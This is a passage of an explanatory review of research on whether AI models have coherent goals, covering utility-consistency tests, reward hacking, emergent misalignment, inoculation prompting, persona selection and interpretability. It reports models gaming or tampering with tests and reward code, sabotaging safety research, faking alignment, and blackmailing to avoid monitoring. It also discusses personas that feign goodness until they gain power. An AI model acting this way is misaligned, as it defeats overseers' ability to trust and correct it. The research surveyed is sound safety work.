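The models understood the ladders. When they compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Their choices also generally followed the rungs. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the language model chose the ladder's option and one in which it didn't, the statistical model ranked the two correctly 91.8% of the time. With the rung labels randomly shuffled, the figure was 66.4%. The preference for higher rungs therefore extended to comparisons left out of the fit, but the language models often violated it locally.

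The results do not support the claim that consistency grows with capability. GPT-5.4 Mini scored better than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, may make the small model's values more consistent than the original's. Smaller models are not better in general, since Nano, the smallest of the three, scored worst without reasoning and almost the same as the full-sized model with it. Reasoning made a larger difference than size within this family, though it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

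The test is also severe in one way, because a single small dip fails the whole curve. If each of the six steps up a ladder independently had an 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average the experiment found. A dip also doesn't have to mean that the model's preferences are circular. If a model chooses one rung over a statement 90% of the time and the next rung over it 80% of the time, it still prefers both rungs to the statement, and no trader could exploit that.

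The test is lenient because a flat curve passes. Someone who would choose curing a disease over any generator, however good, produces a flat curve, and so does someone who ignores the generator's quality. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend, at 58%. GLM-4.5 Base, a model with pretraining only, had the lowest pass rate, at 10.1%, but a reliable upward trend in 87.4% of its curves. The experimenters read its preferences from its word probabilities instead of counting its answers. Probabilities can differ by tiny amounts, which probably gave its curves more chances to dip. Ranking models by pass rate therefore partly ranks them by how decisive their answers are.

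These results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. Three outcomes drawn at random usually differ a lot in value, so noise rarely reverses their order, but neighbouring rungs are close enough in value for noise to reverse them more easily. A model with a rough ranking and some local noise would therefore produce few cycles in the first experiment and many dips in the second. The studies differ more on whether the noise shrinks as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that it does, comparing models that ranged from very small ones to the best of 2024, while Ajayi and colleagues compared mostly good models from 2026 and found no clear trend. Greater capability may remove gross inconsistency early and then stop helping, but neither study followed one family of models over a wide enough range to test this.

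Consistency also varied by subject. Among models without reasoning, the average pass rate was 68% for life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in human writing, which would fit the learned picture. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 100 ladders were about life and species, one about religion and three about personal freedom.

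### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A utility function that changed with the wording of a question would predict behaviour poorly. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they fitted changed in this way by translating their questions into other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request and changing the option labels. They also placed the questions after long passages of unrelated software work. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar under all these changes.

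A change of persona had a much larger effect. The experimenters told Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, that it was a particular American politician, and then asked it the usual kind of question. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. One sentence at the start of the prompt replaced one fairly consistent set of preferences with another, without any change to the weights. The stable utility function therefore seems to belong to the model's default persona. The mathematical picture has no obvious place for a system that contains many utility functions and selects among them by context, while the learned picture predicts something like it.

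The order of the options mattered in some cases. When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and the car when the amount was 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they count such cases as an even split. Counting them this way makes their utility functions better at predicting unseen choices.

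Thornley's distinction between indifference and a preferential gap suggests another reading. If the model were indifferent between 3,000 dollars and the car, it should choose 3,100 dollars over the car. If it answered "A" in both orders at every sum from 2,500 to 4,000 dollars, it would be unable to rank the car against any of those sums. That would be a preferential gap, and its preferences would be incomplete. Averaging the two orders gives an even split in both cases. Greater decisiveness is treated as a sign of completeness, but the experiment did not systematically test whether small improvements break these ties.

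Preferences that depend on the prompt would also cause practical trouble. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder with a fixed private value for the item can do no better than bid that value. If a model values a delivery slot at 40 dollars under one description and 60 under another, it has no single value to bid, and a seller could profit by choosing the description. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. How much this matters depends on how far real prompts shift a model's valuations, and the translations and typing errors hardly shifted GPT-4o's.

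### Choices about risky work

The previous experiments asked models about imaginary events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gave them decisions with consequences inside the experiment. Each model was offered nine programming contracts, one at a time. A correct program earned 1 dollar and an incorrect one cost 1 dollar. Before each contract, the model had to estimate its chance of success and accept or decline. The experimenters chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

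Every model was overconfident. Even after several failures, the average estimate stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to decline about half the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Larger and newer models were not generally better at telling which tasks they could solve, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

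Given these estimates, the decisions were close to rational. At each level of winnings, a model accepted nearly every contract for which its estimate was above some threshold and declined nearly every contract below it. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent, which reveals its utility function *u*. If the threshold is *p* when the agent has won *w* dollars, then

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

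Suppose an agent with no winnings yet accepts contracts only when its estimate is above 70%. If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, then *u*(−1) must be −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar matters to this agent more than twice as much as winning one. All the models were averse to risk in this way.

Barkan and colleagues also count it in the models' favour that every fitted utility function rises with winnings. But the method guarantees this. The equation can be rewritten as

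*p* × (*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)) = (1 − *p*) × (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)),

so if one extra dollar has positive value, every other dollar must too, for any thresholds between 0 and 1. Only the test for a threshold could have come out badly. That test was fairly easy to pass, because the model wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, and the prompt told it to decline contracts when it was not confident.

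The experiment shows that models can apply a decision rule to a goal they are given. It doesn't show that they have a goal of their own, because the goal of maximising profit came from the prompt. Their losses came from wrong beliefs about their own abilities, which are not the main danger in either picture.

### Playing against a copy

If capable agents approach an ideal, they should also come to agree on how to make decisions. Decision theorists disagree about cases in which one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because a player's choice does not affect the other's and defecting earns one more point either way. Evidential decision theory also treats a player's choice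 as evidence of what the other will do. If the other player is a copy who makes the same choice 90% of the time, the expected score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 for defecting, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. Philosophers call such cases Newcomb-like, after a puzzle about a reliable predictor.

These cases are ordinary with language models, since developers can run many copies of one model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play against each other. For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, they scored rationality by how often the players defected, which assumes that causal decision theory's answer is correct. An evidential decision theorist would call defecting against a copy a mistake. The study reported that larger models were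 more rational overall, but its score combines games with logic problems and personality questionnaires. One questionnaire measures how much people enjoy thinking, so a model can gain points by saying that it does.

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) uses questions with an undisputed answer to measure skill, and questions on which decision theorists disagree to measure attitude. It therefore doesn't treat one answer to the disputed questions as correct. Attitudes differed considerably between models, but the more skilled models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which is some evidence of convergence. But philosophers have discussed these puzzles in print, so the models may have picked up a common attitude from similar text or similar post-training. Agreement on such puzzles also doesn't show that models would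 cooperate with copies of themselves in real work.

### Bias and variance

The second prediction concerns failures. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are less well described by a single goal. He asked one group to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. These rankings are impressions, and people may know more about the contradictions of a famous scientist or a large company than about those of an insect.

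Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the impressions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and close to 1 if its mistakes almost cancel out.

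For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests a model's program passed. As a simplified example, suppose there is only one test, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A strong model that passes 99% of the time has an average result of 0.99, so its bias is 0.01. A weak model that passes 5% of the time has a bias of 0.95.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.0001 | 0.9025 |
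| Variance | 0.0099 | 0.0475 |
| Total error | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The strong model has an error-incoherence of almost 1 although it hardly ever fails, and the weak model has a low value because it fails nearly every time. With only one test, the measure equals the pass rate. With many tests, it is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the previous attempt failed. A high value therefore means that trying again often helps, not that the model behaves chaotically most of the time.

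A critic on LessWrong made a related complaint that the first version of the paper called the measure "incoherence", which suggested to readers that the experiments were about confused goals or erratic behaviour in general. The critic also pointed out that the results on model size were mixed and did not show that more capable models are generally less coherent. The researchers replied and renamed the measure "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. Its abstract states that the effect of size depends on the experiment, although a caption in the main text still describes larger systems as "often more incoherent".

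### Length of reasoning and size of model

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in every setting they tested. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety.

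Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the link between longer reasoning and higher error-incoherence. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, separating those in which the model reasoned for longer than usual from the rest. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. But long reasoning may be a result of incoherence and not its cause, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong will probably write more before it answers. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

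The effect of model size on error-incoherence varied with the difficulty of the questions. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Length predicted error-incoherence better than size did, and on science questions of similar length, models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence.

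The trend was cleaner in an artificial experiment, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the bottom of a long, narrow valley. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining error was mostly variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to keep to a long course towards it. However, the networks were trained only to imitate single steps, with no reward for reaching the bottom, so the training did not penalise wandering as reinforcement learning on results would.

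The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They give two reasons besides their experiments. One is that very few possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes by a rule) optimise a fixed goal. But very few write grammatical English either, and training still produces systems that do. The likelihood of consistent goal pursuit depends on how strongly training favours it, which we can't learn by counting possible systems.

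Their other reason is that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Bias builds up too, and it can do so faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with variance 1 and a constant drift of 0.1. After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1. After 100 steps, both are 100. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000. In this simple model, even a slight consistent tendency eventually outweighs the random error. Measurements on tasks of moderate length could therefore miss it.

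Errors that depend on chance are also easier to correct. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the bias stayed the same but the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so an average of 32 answers has about 1/32 of the variance of a single answer. As they acknowledge, this doesn't work for an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email. But developers who want reliable agents have a strong reason to find other ways to reduce variance, and if they succeed, a larger share of the remaining errors will be consistent.

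### Consistent errors and consistent aims

The paper treats bias as corresponding to a wrong goal and variance as corresponding to no stable goal, but neither match is reliable. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured is a consistent error, not a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may simply have learned something false.

An agent with a fixed aim can also act differently every time. A burglar who finds the front door locked tries a window, and if that is locked too, he comes back another night. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample, which is evidence against a single rehearsed answer. Comparing the wording of the responses can't show whether they served one purpose. To find that out, a researcher would have to work out what each response would bring about.

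The choice of tasks also matters. Bias is only defined relative to a right answer, so most of the experiments used questions with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests. On such tasks, developers can reward almost exactly what they want. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. But they worry that if the training objective is badly chosen, the second part would come to dominate as models improve, because better training reduces the other errors but not this one.

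## Training experiments: what goals and character a model acquires

The harm from a badly chosen training objective depends on what the model acquires from it. The model might come to pursue its score, or something else that correlated with a high score in training. On the learned picture, it might instead take on the character of someone who would behave in the rewarded way. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing the training and observing what the model does afterwards.

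### What a reward does to a network

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward, and some writers on AI risk inferred that a very capable trained agent would care about its reward above all else. Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems, rejected this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The reward is a number that the training program uses to change the network's weights. In REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner had in mind, each weight *w* changes by the rule

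*w* ← *w* + η × R × ∂ log *p*/∂*w*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed, and η is again the step size. A large reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, whatever computation inside the network led to it.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. The robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that motive. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press the button instead of binning rubbish. A robot that cares about rubbish would therefore leave the button alone, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

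Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce reward optimisers, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he cites human evolution. They conclude that an AI's goals will be alien, whereas he expects the agent to care about something that its training tasks involved. He accepts that AIXI is a reward optimiser but knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI.

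Levine cites Turner's essay alongside experiments by Langosco and co-authors on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. In the best-known of these, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end. This behaviour fits both the mathematical picture, as competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and the learned picture, as a habit that reflects an accident of the training levels. The agent had learned nothing from human writing, so the experiment can't show whether a human-like character would have made a difference.

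### Cheating without caring about the score

Language models often cheat on tasks with automatic checks, and many people took this as evidence against Turner's view. He replies in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may find an unintended way to pass, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Or it may try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. Nearly all known cases are of the first kind. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

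Turner withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was, as children come to love their friends long before they learn about dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already produce thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. It may also have learned from that text that clever AIs pursue reward. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied contexts and try to influence the reward signal itself.

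Several readers doubted that the distinction matters much. One thought that OpenAI's o3 does "want" to solve the task, but in a sense closer to what the reward measures than to what the user intends, so tampering with the tests counts as solving it. This reader saw evidence that models are not pure reward optimisers, but also that reinforcement learning could make capable AIs at least partly "fitness-seekers". Another found a literal desire for reward plausible, since many people would stimulate their own brains' reward systems if they could do it reliably. One borderline case was a model that had to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer.

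Turner's argument is therefore compatible with a weaker form of the mathematical reading, in which optimisation finds whatever scores well, and a model that has learned to exploit one check will look for others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a natural consequence of how developers train models, and warns that it can escalate into models concealing their intentions. But it isn't obvious why a model that cheats on programming tests should also become dishonest about other things.

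### Training as the choice of a character

The learned picture explains this by the model's character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many different people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that persona. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, don't claim the idea is original. The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators in 2022, and in 2025 another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, stressed how little developers had specified about the character they wanted models to play.

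On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. By Bayes's rule, one insecure program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it equally often, so the examples would not change the probability.

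Marks and colleagues think this strictly Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and said a coin flip would decide between them. One task was a harmless probability question, and the other was to work out how to poison a city's water. The researchers cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the pretrained model that Sonnet 4.5 was built from typically gave the two results about equal chances. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin flip in the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

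This has at least two explanations. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own. People who fear the second possibility picture the model as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme is the view that the model is like an operating system, in that it runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues don't know which view is closest to the truth.

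A model's stated goals are poor evidence for a shoggoth. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about keeping its secret goal hidden, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model had apparently filled in a secret goal that suited an AI character.

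### Insecure code and poisoned fish

In 2025 Betley and co-authors trained models on conversations in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and gives no warning. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. Betley and co-authors did not find it when users in the training conversations said they wanted the insecure code for teaching. Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment in several families of models, including reasoning models, and even after training on unusual aesthetic preferences.

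On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more malicious in general. Writing insecure code doesn't imply malice when the user has asked for it as teaching material. The mathematical picture has no comparable explanation, because nothing in the training examples rewarded praise of Nazis. It would predict a change in how the model writes code. This result is the clearest evidence for the learned picture, although it doesn't prove that the model acquired a human-like character. It may be easier for gradient descent to strengthen a general tendency to do harm than to learn a narrow rule about code.

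Dubiński and colleagues tested whether developers can remove the effect by mixing in good examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

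They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to standard questions when they also instructed the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with 90% insecure code. Cues related to code could still bring out misbehaviour after the insecure code was followed by training on up to 10,000 good conversations.

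The mathematical reading explains part of this. A model that was harmful everywhere would make larger errors on the good examples, so training removes the harm there, but nothing penalises harmful advice about fishing. The mathematical reading doesn't explain why poisoned recipes lead to harmful advice at all. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. That fits the experiment in which one sentence gave Llama 3.3 the preferences of a different politician. But a character that changes with the format of an answer is much less stable than a person's, so a model's behaviour in ordinary conversation may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

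### Learning to cheat on programming tasks

Betley's models copied bad examples prepared for them. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which is closer to the optimisation that the mathematical picture describes. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept the aims of their training. This account follows *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. The most reliable remedy in the original study was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat but does not become broadly misaligned.

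Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would normally fail. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If one attempt in four passes by cheating, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25, so training makes cheating more likely and the three honest attempts less likely. If none of the attempts cheat, all the scores are equal and the weights do not change. This may be why the model never learned to cheat in some runs.

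The researchers then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another model looked for bad behaviour. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to prevent the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and whether it would frame a colleague to expand its own role. In the five runs where the model learned to cheat and no remedy was applied, scores were between 0.25 and 0.36, and misalignment rose as cheating became established. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

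This comparison comes closest to separating the two readings. Both groups of models learned to cheat, and the same tests rewarded them for it. If only the score mattered, the groups should have turned out alike. But the cheating implied something different in each group about the character who did it.

Two findings are reasons for caution about inoculation prompts. Golechha and co-authors, in another replication that Jose and Stastny mention, found no measurable benefit from them. Dubiński and colleagues, who tested inoculation on models trained to copy examples, found that it partly hides the problem. The models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the prompt meant the opposite. This effect was smaller but still present when models trained on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, or on examples that included reasoning.

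Jose and Stastny's main experiment is harder for the persona account to explain. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as helpful because it shows developers where their tests are weak. The model came to agree, kept to this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. On that account, cheating should then have been weak evidence of a bad character, as it is with an inoculation prompt. But after learning to cheat, the four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than all five trained without them. If the documents had no effect, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (1 in 126). The documents had already made the model worse on the blackmail test before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

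In a further experiment, models trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did adopt those views when they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A defender of the persona account could plausibly add that 56,000 documents are few compared with a model's pretraining data, but the account would be more useful if it predicted which associations will prevail. The experiment also shows that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change it.

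### Whether a good character lasts

If training selects a character, developers should be able to select a good one. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and co-authors (2026), who added descriptions of AIs to the pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved better when the added descriptions were of well-behaved AIs and worse when they were of malign ones. But training does not reliably produce the intended character. Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment found several problems, including the kind of behaviour seen when models blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas.

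A model's good character may also not last. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and co-authors (2026) of alignment midtraining, which teaches good behaviour between pretraining and post-training. The effects often did not survive further post-training or carry over to more realistic tests. Jose and Stastny also cite a study by Khursheed and co-authors (2026) that used conversations based on a written constitution to protect models against emergent misalignment. Adding artificial documents brought no improvement, and the models misbehaved more often in response to particular cues.

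There is less evidence about very long reinforcement learning. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the intuitive impression that the persona account did not become worse at predicting what models do. They expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no persona. Networks can acquire such goals without pretraining, since some that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone. But a model that starts with thousands of personas has less need to learn goal-directed behaviour from scratch, because it can adapt what it already knows about how people pursue goals.

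They also describe a mixed case, in which developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's interest. No persona would be trying to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole would behave as if it were. The mathematical reading would then be right about the system, and the learned reading would be right about each persona. A developer who examined only the Assistant's personality would miss the system's aim.

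### Personas beyond human level

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts that the persona account is roughly true of present models but argues that it will fail for superintelligence. A persona influences both which plans a model considers and how it chooses among them. If a baby is sitting between a robot and the coffee machine, a robot with a kind persona won't propose kicking the baby aside, and would reject the plan if it came up. This works because the training data contain many kind people making ordinary choices, but since they contain no kind superintelligence, a superintelligent model would have to extrapolate, especially when a choice involved concepts no human has had.

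People who became far more intelligent would have to extrapolate too. But the essayist thinks they would do it by reflecting and revising their goals in a human way, while a model would become more intelligent by training on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems. He doesn't claim to know exactly how either process works, but he argues that two different processes are unlikely to produce the same values, and that even a small difference could be fatal.

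One reader pointed out that the comparison is unfair unless the essayist says how the people would become more intelligent, since drugs or brain implants might distort their values as much as reinforcement learning distorts a model's. Another doubted that a model's character would change suddenly when it passed some threshold of intelligence, and expected the motives that training had strengthened to persist. On this view, the danger is a persona that only pretends to be good, perhaps because it resents its work, and stops pretending once it has enough power. The mathematical picture includes the same warning about good behaviour from weak systems, but here the hidden motive comes from human writing.

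In a further reply, the commenter said that short-term rewards don't seem to give models strong views about the long-term future. The commenter suspected that developers could train an extremely good programming model to pursue many different visions of the future without making it worse at programming. This claim resembles the orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a reason for alarm. The claim is reassuring only if developers know how to choose the vision and make it last.

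Another participant argued that reinforcement learning can move a model only a limited distance from its original persona, because it trains the model on its own more successful attempts. If training keeps the best of 1,000 attempts, it can make any behaviour at most 1,000 times more likely. An act with a probability of one in a billion would rise to at most one in a million. But the limit applies to each round of selection, and after two more such rounds it would allow the act to become certain. The argument is therefore reassuring about a modest amount of reinforcement learning, but much less so about the amount the essayist has in mind.

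The most practical reply is to avoid extrapolating to superintelligence. Developers could first build AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, whose characters the training data do cover, and leave much of the remaining problem to them. The essayist expects that companies would retrain any model that refused to help build its successors, and that the model's drive to write code for its developer would outlast its scruples. The plan therefore needs a character that survives both the reinforcement learning that makes a model a competent researcher and its developer's commercial interests. Researchers can already test the effect of the reinforcement learning by measuring a model's character at intervals during training.

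## Studies of network internals: is there a separate goal, world-model or planner?

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether one part stores a goal, another represents the world and a third makes plans. Neither the model's behaviour nor the theorems by Richens and co-authors can show this.

A single representation of a goal, active across many tasks, would support the mathematical picture. Editing it should redirect the model's behaviour everywhere and leave its knowledge intact. If the learned picture is right, researchers should instead find many tendencies that each operate only in some contexts, and no part that ranks outcomes in general.

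### Reading and editing activations

As a network processes its input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read something from these numbers, such as whether a chess piece is on a particular square. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned constant, adds up the products and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. If its outputs are correct on new inputs, the activations contain that information.

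The network may not use that information, though. For example, the activations of a network that judges whether hotel reviews are favourable may also reveal how long each review is, even if length never affects the verdict. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself. A large enough probe that reads only the positions of chess pieces could learn to find good moves, whether or not the network had found them.

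Researchers therefore edit activations as well as read them. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. They can also add a chosen pattern to the activations or remove one. If editing the activations that seem to encode a piece's location changes the network's move to match, the network probably uses that information.

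### Planning in game-playing networks

Chess programs usually plan with a search procedure that a programmer wrote. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a network can learn to look ahead by itself. They studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which suggests moves without an external search. Patching showed that activations on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Some of the network's attention heads, which pass information between squares, carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

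These results come from positions chosen to require look-ahead, mostly puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. But how it looked ahead varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concluded that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override look-ahead.

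Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. have reported planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Together with the chess results, these findings show that a trained network can be more than a collection of simple reflexes. But Leela's habits sometimes override its planner, which fits the mathematical picture less well.

The chess studies also reveal little about goals, because Leela's only aim is to play chess well, and storing that aim separately would help it little. A language model's aim changes with each request. It also learned from human writing rather than from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may plan differently from Leela, or less often.

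### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals, maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI with publicly available weights. The model received a grid as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

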